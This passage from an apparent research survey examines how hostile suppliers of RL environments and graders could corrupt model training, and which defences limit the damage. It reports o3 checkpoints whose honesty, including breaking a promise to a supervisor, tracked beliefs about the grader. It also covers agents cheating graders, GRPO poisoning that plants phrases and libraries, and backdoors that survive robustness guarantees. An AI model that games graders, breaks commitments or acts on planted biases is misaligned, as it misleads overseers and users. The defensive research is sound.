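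Reward-seeking differs from cheating. An agent may skip difficult tests out of fixed habit, without considering the grader, while a reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as it believes that good behaviour earns the reward. Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably distinguish the two, because a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down. Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards is not reliable either, since models may distrust such claims.

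Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training. They made two copies of it and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One set of documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and that OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other set implied the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate when the grader favours comprehensions) − (rate when the leadership favours them)

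where each rate is the share of programs that use comprehensions. If the copies use them 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 points. A model that likes comprehensions for its own reasons would use them equally often in both copies, which gives a gap of zero, and a model that sides with the leadership would have a negative gap. Setting the grader against another authority is important, because a model that simply heard that graders like comprehensions might start using them in the belief that users like them too.

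The method passed two checks on models whose inclinations the researchers knew. Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had learned to please. The grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in a version of the same model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the original. Since the original also had a clear gap, a positive gap alone does not prove that somebody has tampered with a model.

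The researchers then measured several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found it could not finish its task without that tool. In the late checkpoint, whether it broke the promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward finished tasks or honesty, but in the early checkpoint this belief made little difference.

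This is stronger evidence of a goal than anything in the studies of cheating, because the late model changed different behaviours, apparently to serve the same goal. It adjusted its coding style in one test and its honesty in another to suit what it believed about the grader. The measurement does not show whether the model valued approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both.

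A reward-seeking agent would be useful to a hostile provider but not loyal to it. During training, it would readily learn whatever the provider's grader rewards. After training, anyone who could influence its beliefs about the grader could steer it, including a rival of the provider. The answer "4" suggests that this might take very little. The agent might also pass a developer's safety tests only because it recognizes that they reward good behaviour.

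The finding may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the measurement on public checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after its training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was a project from a course for AI safety researchers, so it is weaker evidence than a study by two organisations with access to o3. But its code and data are public, and its result agrees with the weak spread of cheating in the same family of models.

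One possible reason is the variety of training tasks. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which a narrow range of tasks favours separate habits, each suited to one kind of task, while a wide range favours reasoning about reward, because that works on every kind of task. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more variety is needed for it to become dominant. If real training works like this, developers who buy environments from many vendors to avoid depending on one may make reward-seeking more likely. A single provider would have little influence over this, since the developer chooses the mixture. Nobody has shown that variety explains the difference between o3 and Olmo, which also differ in scale, data and many other ways.

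### Good behaviour spreads too

If emergent misalignment happens because rewards change a model's character, the effects of rewarding good conduct should also spread beyond the training tasks. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations that put traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction under pressure, and mixed a small number of them into ordinary reinforcement learning. A comparison model received the same amount of training without these conversations.

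The model with the extra material did better on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, which covered deception, cheating, harmful advice and other failings. In a narrower version of the experiment, all the extra conversations were about health, and the model still improved on tests of cheating and deception unrelated to health. In another version, the extra conversations excluded health and science, and the model still improved on health tests graded against doctors' criteria.

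The improvement also held up against prompts and training that encouraged bad behaviour. Prompts to play a harmful character affected the model less than they affected the comparison model, although both responded equally well to prompts for helpful behaviour. After training on bad medical advice, the model's medical answers deteriorated somewhat less than those of another model, and its behaviour on other subjects deteriorated far less. That other model had received no reinforcement learning, so the good material may not explain the whole difference, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

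*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B with open data and only 100 updates. The effects were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was not good enough to teach those models anything, and that newer models had less room to improve.

The health experiment is the most relevant to hostile providers. Someone who supplied only health conversations could apparently influence how honestly a model behaves elsewhere, and OpenAI had earlier found that bad health data causes broad misalignment. But even the health conversations rewarded general traits, such as admitting uncertainty, rather than an arbitrary action, such as naming a particular drug. An attacker who wanted equally broad effects would have to reward a recognizable kind of bad character, which a developer who read the material might notice.

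### Broad or confined?

Some researchers think that what reinforcement learning teaches stays close to the training tasks. In the online discussion of *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one contributor argued that o3 wants to solve the task at all costs only in certain kinds of programming, and that this probably does not generalize. The contributor also worried that smarter models might care about success more broadly if the trend continued. The limited transfer in the vulnerability games and the Olmo models' low scores on general questions support the argument that generalization is limited. The later measurements of o3 count against it to some extent, because the grader influenced honesty as well as coding style.

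Differences between models seem to explain part of the disagreement. The effects were largest in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own models and weakest in Olmo, and Samyani and Jozdien saw large differences between models with a single method. Null results in small open models are therefore weak evidence that leading models would be unaffected. Developers of leading models also cannot assume that their own model will spread a trait as Anthropic's did.

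How far the effects of training spread probably also depends on the kind of behaviour rewarded. They spread most widely when the rewarded conduct was something people would call dishonest, harmful or admirable, and inoculation reduced the spread in Anthropic's model by changing whether the conduct broke a rule. Choosing one competent software library over another does not reflect on character, so there is less reason to expect it to affect how a model treats its users. Even the preference for the United Kingdom that Draganov and colleagues instilled did not carry over from direct comparisons to a question about the model's favourite country.

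No published experiment appears to have trained an agent to favour a vendor and then tested whether it finds another way to do so when the usual one is blocked. Such a test would be inexpensive to run on an open model. The evidence so far suggests that the agent would switch to its next choice of library, unless the training had also taught it that it was serving the vendor's interests.

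## What robust aggregation and corruption-tolerant learning can guarantee

A developer who cannot tell which provider is hostile may still be able to limit the harm. Methods from robust statistics give nearly the right answer when some of the data are false, even if nobody knows which. Researchers have used them to combine reports from several sources, which is called robust aggregation, and to train agents on partly corrupted experience. Both uses have mathematical guarantees, but these depend on assumptions that often don't hold in the market for training environments.

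### Several graders for one answer

Suppose ten graders score the same answer. Eight honest ones give 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and two dishonest ones give 1.0. The honest scores average 0.5, but the mean of all ten is 0.6. The median, or middle value, is 0.5 with or without the dishonest scores. A trimmed mean, which drops the two highest and two lowest scores before averaging, gives about 0.53.

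Statisticians compare such methods by their breakdown point, the smallest share of false values that can move the result as far as the attacker likes. A single false value can do this to a mean, however many true values there are, so the mean's breakdown point is zero. The median's is one half, and a trimmed mean's is the share of values it drops at each end, here 20%. Because the scores in this case lie between 0 and 1, two graders out of ten can shift even the mean by at most 0.2.

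A high breakdown point does not guarantee a small error. If the honest graders had given scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8, the median and mean would both be 0.45. Two false scores of 1.0 would raise the median to 0.55 and the mean to 0.56, so the median would be hardly any better. The median worked well in the first case because the honest graders nearly agreed.

Even a small remaining error can matter in training. Suppose a model makes eight attempts that all deserve the same score, and the two dishonest graders inflate only one of them. The trimmed mean gives that attempt 0.53 and the others 0.50. Under GRPO, this gap reinforces the inflated attempt as strongly as if it were the only success among the eight. The median would have given all eight the same score, but only because the honest graders agreed so closely.

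### Combining gradients from many machines

Most research on robust aggregation deals with gradients. When many machines train one model, each machine uses its own data to compute a gradient, a list with one adjustment for every weight in the model. A central server then combines the lists. Researchers call a machine Byzantine if it might send anything, whether because of an attack or a malfunction.

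The server can take a coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean, computed separately for each position in the lists. Another method, Krum, picks the submitted gradient with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. With ten machines, up to two of which may send false gradients, it counts the six nearest neighbours. An extreme gradient is far from the honest ones, so Krum is unlikely to pick it.

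Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate the coordinate-wise methods can be. In their setting, m machines hold n data points each, all drawn from the same source, and a share α of the machines is false. For strongly convex problems, which have a single best solution that training can find reliably, the error in the learned weights is at most about

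- α/√n + 1/√(nm) for the trimmed mean
- α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n for the median

These expressions omit constants, logarithmic factors and the number of weights. Yin and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve an error below about α/√n + 1/√(nm), so the trimmed mean is close to the best possible. But the developer must choose what fraction to trim, and the guarantee holds only if that fraction is at least α.

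The term 1/√(nm) is the sampling error that would exist without attackers, and α/√n is the error they add. With 100 machines, 10,000 data points on each and attackers controlling 10% of the machines, both terms are 0.001, so the attack roughly doubles the error. Adding machines reduces only the sampling error. Adding data to each machine reduces both terms, because the honest machines' gradients become more alike and attackers have to send gradients closer to them to pass as honest.

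In a test on recognizing handwritten digits, 2 of 40 machines trained on reversed labels, with 0 marked as 9, 1 as 8 and so on. With ordinary averaging, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. The median kept it at 87.2% and the trimmed mean at 86.9%.

Under weaker assumptions about the data, the error of both coordinate-wise methods grows with the square root of the number of weights, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). For a model with a billion weights, that is a factor of about 32,000 in the worst case. Better estimators avoid this factor but need more computation.

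### When honest sources disagree

The bounds of Yin and colleagues apply when every honest machine draws its data from the same source. Environment providers do not meet this condition, because a developer deliberately buys environments that teach different things, such as spreadsheets and programming.

When some providers lie, no method can guarantee recovering the average of the honest reports. For example, eight providers report 0 and two report 1. If the two that reported 1 are lying, the honest average is 0. If two of those that reported 0 are lying, it is 0.25. The developer sees the same ten numbers either way, so no calculation can tell the two cases apart. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) uses an argument like this to prove that the unavoidable error can grow with the ratio of dishonest to honest users.

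Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove the corresponding result for gradients. They measure the diversity of the honest sources by ζ², the average squared distance between an honest source's gradient and the average of all the honest ones. If a share δ of the sources is false, then for any training method there are problems on which

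squared length of the honest gradient at the end of training ≥ (a constant) × δζ²

The honest gradient would be zero at the best solution, so the right-hand side measures how far from that solution training must stop. Doubling the share of attackers doubles this limit, and doubling the typical distance between honest sources quadruples it. More data or longer training does not reduce it. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves a similar lower bound by constructing two problems with different solutions that look identical after robust aggregation. In some cases ζ² has no upper bound, and *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) gives ordinary least-squares regression as an example.

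Karimireddy and colleagues also showed that robust methods can do damage even without an attack. If half of the sources report +1 and slightly more than half report −1, the average is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return −1. The table shows the accuracy of digit classifiers trained on sources with very different data. In the middle column, five of the 25 sources were attackers that copied one honest source, which gave that source too much weight. The last column shows accuracy under the same attack with "bucketing", in which the server averages random pairs of gradients before applying the robust method.

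| Method | Uneven data, no attackers | Copying attack | Copying attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Centred clipping takes an average but shortens any gradient that lies far from a reference point. When all the sources had similar data, every method stayed above 90% under the copying attack.

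The plain average did best here because a copy of an honest gradient cannot shift it very far, but it has no protection against an extreme gradient. Bucketing makes the gradients more alike, but each false one can corrupt a whole pair, so the share of corrupted inputs may double. Centred clipping did well throughout, but someone has to choose the distance at which it starts to shorten gradients, and the right distance depends on how diverse the honest sources are.

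An honest provider of training environments might produce gradients unlike everyone else's because it is the only one supplying tax tasks. Discarding those gradients would leave the model with no training on tax, but keeping them would let an attacker gain the same access by specializing. The developer also lacks other sources to compare, because one company normally supplies both the tasks and the grader for its own environment. A dishonest provider would therefore be the only source within that environment, rather than a minority of 10% or 20%.

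Karimireddy and colleagues find an exception. If a single model can satisfy every honest source perfectly, the honest gradients all shrink to zero as training approaches that model. A false gradient then stands out more and more, and training can reach the best solution as long as the attackers' share is small enough. Assuming that such a model exists is often realistic for image classifiers with more weights than they need. One agent could in principle pass every honest test too, but developers keep replacing the tasks that their agent has mastered with harder ones, so the honest gradients never vanish.

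Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee also concerns overall accuracy. They leave backdoors as an open problem and note that diverse data makes backdoors easier to plant.

### Why capped scores do not help much

A developer who cannot compare providers might try to limit each one's influence by capping its rewards. This works when a few false scores are mixed with honest ones. If seven attempts have honest scores between 0 and 1 and an attacker gives the eighth a score of 64, that score dominates the group. Capping scores at 1 removes most of the problem.

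The cap does nothing when one provider scores all eight attempts, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes it. Suppose the provider gives 1 to the attempt it likes and 0 to the rest, and the developer squeezes all scores into the range from 0.4 to 0.6. The mean is now 0.425 and the standard deviation is about 0.066, so the favoured attempt gets an advantage of 0.175/0.066, or +2.65, the same as without the cap.

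Some developers might therefore remove the division, so that a difference of 0.01 between one score and the other seven would produce an advantage of only about 0.009. But a provider could produce large advantages by using the full range of scores from 0 to 1, as an honest unit test does. Any cap tight enough to prevent this would also prevent the agent from learning anything from the honest test. The developer can still limit the share of training tasks that each provider supplies, which reduces the provider's overall influence but leaves it in full control of its own tasks.

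### Attacks on shared GRPO training

The closest tests of these ideas on language models come from decentralized training, in which computers with different owners share the work of generating answers to train on. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) attacked such a system. The attackers had no influence over the rewards. They submitted correct answers that also contained extra material, which the honest participants scored themselves and trained on. Because GRPO gives every token of an answer the same credit, the honest participants' models learned the extra material along with the solution.

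In the main experiments, one of four participants was malicious, and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. Within 40 rounds of training, an irrelevant phrase appeared in almost all of the honest models' answers. A false sum spread to about 90% of the relevant answers. The honest models' answers also more than doubled in length, which would make the models expensive to run. In programming, more than half of the honest models' solutions came to import a software library that the attacker might own, even though every reward was accurate.

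A median or trimmed mean of the rewards could not have helped, because the poisoned answers earned the same rewards as good ones. Blagoev and colleagues also considered discarding answers with unusual rewards, but rejected the idea because a rare high score early in training often comes from the first attempt that solved the problem, and the model needs that attempt to improve.

The result depended heavily on who controlled a group. When all participants answered the same questions, honest and poisoned answers competed within each group, and the attack failed if the attackers' share was very low. When each participant chose its own questions and supplied the whole group, the attack worked almost as well with a small share as with a large one. Blagoev and colleagues calculate that an attacker in this position does best to fill half of the group with correct, poisoned answers and the other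 half with worthless ones. This is because, if a share p of the group scores 1 and the rest score 0, the poisoned answers' share multiplied by their advantage is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is one half. An environment provider that writes the grader has this kind of control over a group, though it cannot write the agent's answers.

They tested two defences based on the answers themselves. One checks whether each token is among the 50 that the shared model considers most likely at that point. This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the library. It missed the false sum because a small model sometimes makes that mistake anyway, and it missed the long answers because the model had written them itself. The check also works only if all participants run the same model.

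The other defence uses a separate language model, with 14 billion parameters, to judge whether an answer is correct and free of anything malicious. If the judge rejects the answer, the reward becomes zero. This defence completely blocked the phrase and the library, but not the long answers. The false sum spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it. Having the judge reason before deciding reduced its acceptance of answers with the irrelevant phrase from 86% to 3.75%, though it then also rejected about a quarter of good answers. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, accepted 37% of the answers with the phrase, apparently because it focused on the mathematics.

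These defences worked largely because the additions were strange. There is no good reason to import an unknown library, but importing a well-known vendor's library may be sensible in any single solution. Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defences, and warn that such attackers might find wording that gets past the judge.

### Learning from partly corrupted experience

Aggregation needs several sources of the same information. Other research studies what an agent can learn from a single stream of experience when part of it is false. The usual measure is regret, calculated from the true rewards, and the aim is for it to grow as slowly as possible with the amount of corruption, C.

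Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, began this work for tasks with many steps, where an attacker may change both the rewards and the world's responses. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to make the cost of corruption a separate term in the bound for such tasks. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, then reached the best possible form for small worlds whose states and actions fit in a table:

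regret ≲ √T + C

where T is the number of episodes. Their algorithm does not need to know C. It runs several learners side by side, each designed for a different amount of corruption, and aims to do about as well as the best of them.

Suppose an agent trains for 1,000,000 episodes with total rewards between 0 and 1, and an attacker falsifies 100,000 of them as badly as possible. Then √T is 1,000 and C is 100,000, so almost all of the permitted loss, about 0.1 per episode, comes from the corruption. Longer training doesn't help if the attacker keeps corrupting one episode in ten, because C grows as fast as T. The bound is still much better than earlier results. According to Wei and colleagues, the bound from Chen and colleagues was √T + C², which is about 10 billion here and so guarantees nothing, because the agent cannot lose more than 1,000,000.

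Wei and colleagues' definition of C seriously weakens the guarantee, because it counts the largest change the attacker would make to any action's reward in each round, whether or not the agent takes that action. In the earlier example, where A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.5, the attacker's lies about A added up to only 200 over 100,000 rounds. But the attacker was ready to lie by 0.4 in every round, so C is 40,000. An agent that always chooses B loses only 30,000 in reward, so the guarantee holds even if the attack succeeds completely.

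Later work counts only the lies that the attacker tells. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, study an attacker who sees the agent's choice before changing the reward, as a grader does. When there are K actions described by d features, their algorithm has a regret of about

√(dT log K) + dC

apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on the dC. For A and B, with d = 2 and C = 200, this comes to roughly 800, far below the 30,000 that the agent loses by settling on B. The attack that fooled an ordinary learner would thus fail.

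Di and Gu also explain why rarely tried actions are a weak point. Many algorithms multiply an action's reward by more the less often they try it. If an agent tries an action in 1% of rounds, it multiplies the reward by 100, so a lie of 0.4 counts as 40.

This is consistent with the result that every no-regret learner is vulnerable in an attackable environment, because Di and Gu's algorithm has to know the attacker's budget in advance. If the attacker exceeds that budget, the guarantee no longer applies. Preparing for a larger budget raises the regret that the guarantee permits. A vendor that writes its own grader has no fixed budget, so no value of C is safe to assume. The factor d also weakens the guarantee as the number of features grows. With 1,000 features, lies adding up to 200 could add as much as 200,000 to the regret.

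The guarantees get weaker as the setting comes closer to modern training. When rewards and transitions are linear in the features, Wei and colleagues' practical algorithm has a regret of about √((1 + C)T), which is 316,000 for the million episodes above. Their other algorithm achieves √T + C but requires too much computation to use. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) covers policy optimization, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO, but again only for small worlds. Its bound grows with the fourth power of the number of states, a factor of 100 million for just 100 states, and a language model enters a new state with almost every token.

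### Filtering corrupted episodes

A developer may prefer to measure corruption as the share ε of episodes that an attacker controls completely, rather than as a total amount. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives guarantees for this case. The attacker in the paper sees every action and can replace any reward or next state in the corrupted episodes.

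They prove that when an attacker controls a share ε of episodes, no algorithm can reliably get within ε/(2(1 − γ)) of the best policy, even with unlimited data. The largest possible total reward is 1/(1 − γ), so an attacker who controls 1% of episodes can cause an unavoidable loss of 0.5% of that maximum. The proof again uses two worlds that have different best policies but that the attacker can make look the same.

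If rewards stay between 0 and 1, a standard method called natural policy gradient gets within a multiple of √ε of the best policy without any special defence. If the attacker can use rewards of any size, a new method, filtered policy gradient, gets within a multiple of ε^(1/4). For an ε of 1%, these quantities are 0.1 and about 0.32. The multiples matter a great deal. For natural policy gradient, the bound is

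W √(|A|κε / (1 − γ)³)

where |A| is the number of actions, κ is at best 1 and measures how well the starting positions cover the situations that matter, and W is at least as large as the best policy's total reward. The bound tells the developer something only if the square root is below 1. With two actions and γ = 0.9, that requires ε to be below 0.0005, or one episode in 2,000. With γ = 0.99, it requires fewer than one in two million.

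Filtered policy gradient looks for groups of episodes that pull the agent's estimates in an unusual direction. It fits a simple model of how rewarding each action is, computes how each episode would change that model, and finds the direction in which these changes vary most. If they vary too much, it removes the episodes that stand out along that direction and fits the model again.

The filtered algorithm did far better in experiments than its guarantee requires. Zhang and colleagues corrupted 1% of episodes in six simulated robot tasks by reversing the rewards and multiplying them by up to 64. A standard algorithm failed in all six, while the filtered version did about as well as without an attack. In one demonstration with a multiplier of 100, the standard algorithm taught the simulated cheetah to run backwards, but the filtered version still taught it to run forwards. The filter caught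 more of the false rewards when they were larger. With multipliers of up to 4, the standard algorithm worked without a filter on the hardest task.

That attack was meant to ruin the agent's performance, the kind of harm these guarantees limit. They do much less to rule out backdoors. A guarantee of near-optimal reward covers the situations the agent normally meets, and the trigger is absent from those. The agents that Rathbun and colleagues trained in a malicious simulator could be optimal on the honest version of their task and still respond to the trigger. An agent could therefore satisfy the strictest bound in this literature and still have a backdoor. A preference between two equally good libraries doesn't reduce reward either, so an agent with such a preference could also satisfy every one of these bounds.

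### Defences that model the attacker

A defender who knows how an attacker chooses its changes can sometimes do without a limit on their size. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that learns offline from a fixed set of rewards. They assume that the attacker made the smallest change that would make the target policy best by a margin ε. This leaves a detectable pattern in the rewards, because the competing policies that the attacker had to hold back end up exactly ε behind the target.

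In the example with A and B, the smallest change that puts B ahead by a margin of 0.1 is to report 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B. An agent that knows the margin notices that A's reported reward is exactly 0.1 below B's. The true rewards could then be 0.6 + x for A and 0.7 − x for B, where x is any number from zero up. The agent cannot find out x, but if it chooses A and B equally often, it earns an average of 0.65 whatever x is. That is more than the 0.5 it would actually earn by choosing B, as the attacker wants, but less than the 0.8 it would earn from A. If there was no attack and x is zero, the agent earns 0.05 less than it would by always choosing B.

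Banihashem and colleagues derive defence policies for larger problems and prove that such a policy's true score is never lower than its score under the poisoned rewards. In a test world with four states, the attacker's policy had a true score of −0.42, the defence policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. They show that under some conditions the defence policy can do worse than the attacker's.

However, the attacker can easily avoid leaving this trace. If the attacker reports 0.4 for A, the gap is 0.3, and an agent that expects a margin of at most 0.1 finds nothing suspicious and chooses B.

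A model can also learn to resist attackers by training against them. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) study a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that chooses each action from a history of actions and rewards without changing its weights. They train it together with a population of attackers. Each attacker learns to falsify the rewards in one task so that the model does badly, and is penalised for exceeding its budget. Meanwhile, the model learns to predict the best action from the falsified history.

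In problems with a single state, the trained model did significantly better against a learned attacker than standard algorithms did, including ones designed for corrupted rewards. It kept this advantage in tasks with several steps and against attackers that adapt to the model. But the method protects the model against false rewards it reads in use, after training. During training it needs uncorrupted tasks and a trusted source for the best action in each, which a developer with an untrusted supplier lacks. The attackers also tried only to lower the model's reward, not to teach it a chosen behaviour.

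### When there is only one source of reward

All of these methods assume something that limits the corruption, such as an honest majority, a cap on the total amount of corruption or a predictable attacker. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that some such assumption is necessary. In one example, a cleaning robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. Its designers know that this reward is false, but the robot sees only the reward numbers, which would be the same in a world where showers are valuable and all the other rewards are wrong.

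The theorem generalizes this example. For every world with true rewards R between 0 and 1, there is a mirror world with true rewards 1 − R and a different pattern of corruption, in which the agent observes the same rewards and so behaves the same way. If its true reward averages 0.9 per step in one world, it averages 0.1 in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, when no pattern of corruption is ruled out, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

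Knowing that most rewards are correct is not enough either. Everitt and colleagues describe worlds in which at most two states have false rewards, and an agent that reasons carefully about possible corruption still ends up in one of those states. With ten states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.9 reward per step in the long run, as much as an agent that trusts every reward.

The agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so nothing contradicts a false reward. It can avoid this problem by learning about each state from elsewhere, for example from a person who evaluates a description of the situation. If at most q of these observation points are corrupt, the agent can learn the true rewards as long as it can observe each state either from one point known to be safe or from more than 2q points. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer.

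A grader is a developer's equivalent of an observation point. If up to two graders might give false scores, each answer needs scores from five graders, unless the developer has one it knows it can trust. The graders must also fail independently. Five graders from five vendors offer little protection if they all use the same answer key, or if the same attacker has tampered with the language model behind them.

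Language models can do some of this cross-checking. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of models exchanged answers, filtered out unreliable ones and revised their own. This improved results on mathematics and common-sense questions even when some members gave false information. But nobody appears to have tested whether similar groups would grade reliably during training.

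Voting also works only when honest graders agree. They should agree on whether a program passes its tests, but they may well differ on which of two good libraries is better. If three honest graders split two to one, two dishonest graders can side with the minority and decide the result.

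## What a training pipeline should check and quarantine

Robust averaging offers little protection when one provider supplies both a task and its grader, so a developer also has to check the environment itself. The developer can quarantine the environment by keeping it from affecting the model's weights until it passes those checks. Most current checks were meant to catch accidental flaws or cheating agents. Some also work against a hostile provider, but others work only if the provider is honest.

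### Accepting a delivery

The simplest precaution is to save a complete copy of the tasks, grader and simulator and compute its cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. Official guidance on training data supports this. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that developers confirm the integrity of training data before use and look for signs of poisoning. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies, recommends recording where data came from and using checksums and digital signatures to detect changes.

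Signatures help against an intruder who alters an honest vendor's files after signing, but not against a dishonest vendor, whose signature is valid. The fixed copy is more useful against a dishonest vendor because it stops the vendor from delivering a clean environment for inspection and changing it later. It costs almost nothing to store, but the developer has to repeat the checks after every update, and the vendor has to hand over code that it may prefer to keep secret.

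### Testing the grader

A developer learns more from running a grader than from reading it. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning trained teams of agents in 147 environments. The company audited the environments beforehand, then examined the agents' attempts every one to three days during training. By the end it had made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories, and had first noticed many types of flaw in the attempts rather than in the code. Sixty environments had revealed some form of the reference answer to the agent.

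One quick test of an environment is to submit worthless answers. In an environment that asked agents to build an interpreter for a programming language, a program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. Zarov and colleagues recommend checking that empty, constant and do-nothing answers all score about zero.

Plausible wrong answers are harder to produce. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models write wrong solutions to 49 programming tasks and ran them all. The grader accepted a solution that behaved differently from the reference on 22.4% of the tasks when one model was the attacker, and on 57.8% when a newer model was. The rate depends on the attacker as well as the grader, so a low rate against a weak model is little evidence that the grader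 is reliable.

Running the solutions was essential, because language models judged them poorly. When the attacking model could not see the reference, 31% of the "wrong" solutions that passed were actually the correct fix. A model also predicted whether new tests would block the wrong solutions. Rajan could check 42 of its positive predictions by running the test, and 16 of them were wrong.

These checks are cheap. Rajan spent $45.88 on model fees, or about five cents per solution, to compare 873 solutions from an open agent's training data with their references. Repairs take much more work. The maintainers of one benchmark spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks.

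*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) automates grader repairs. One model looks for ways to get full marks without doing the task, and another patches the grader. The system accepts a patch only if known good solutions still pass and a fresh agent can still solve the task. On 102 command-line tasks, the share of attempts in which Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. Its success rate when working honestly fell only slightly, from 93.1% to 91.2%. But when Opus 5 could read the grader's code, it still cheated successfully in 63.1% of attempts.

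All three studies treat the agent as the opponent, and the two that look for wrong solutions rely on a reference solution that the task's author supplied. If the vendor is hostile, it also writes that reference. When the reference uses the vendor's library and the grader rejects working solutions that use any other library, a search for wrong solutions that pass will not detect the problem.

A developer can look for this bias with matched pairs, which are two working solutions that differ in only one feature, such as which library they use. An unbiased grader should give both the same score, and even a gap of 0.01 matters under GRPO. This check is a suggestion, not an established practice, and the developer has to guess which feature to vary. The planted bad answers that Huang and colleagues used to test customers' graders have the same limitation.

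Some developers may not have the staff for any of this. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, November 2026) proposed placing auditors inside Chinese AI laboratories to find and fix faulty environments from domestic vendors. According to CMLKevin and Sun, the laboratories assign too few people to this because they want senior researchers to work on capabilities and want to avoid delays. The audits are only a plan, and they would target accidental loopholes. Auditors who saw the same vendor's products at several laboratories might also notice a bias that a single customer would miss, though the laboratories would have to trust the auditors.

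### Scoring on the developer's own machines

Even a sound grader can return false scores if a vendor runs it on its own servers. The vendor could score one customer's answers differently, or start doing so after the customer has finished testing. The developer can prevent this by running a fixed copy of the grader itself and ignoring any score from outside.

In-house scoring also protects the grader from the agent. Zeng and colleagues first move the grader into a separate sandbox, an isolated workspace that receives only the files the agent was supposed to produce. This step alone reduced Opus 5's successful cheating from 69.9% to 30.1% of attempts. Zarov and colleagues likewise keep the reference answers outside the agents' workspace and check from outside whether anyone has altered the files the grader uses.

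Recomputing scores with the vendor's grader takes little computing power when the grader is a program that runs tests. A learned grader needs more, and the vendor may refuse to release its weights. In that case, the developer can compare a sample of the vendor's scores with those from an independent grader. If 0.5% of the scores are false, a random sample of 600 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false score. Recomputing scores with the vendor's grader reveals tampering after delivery, but not a wrong answer key, because the developer's copy of the grader has the same key.

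### Recorded and offline services

A live service is harder to freeze at one version, because the developer does not have its code and its responses can change from day to day. The developer can instead record those responses or replace the service with an offline copy.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had moved the training of its most advanced models into offline environments. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models now use a stored copy of the web, although some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. The move was meant to contain the models rather than to protect what they learn. A model trained with a corrupted grader learns the same false lesson whether or not its environment is connected to the internet.

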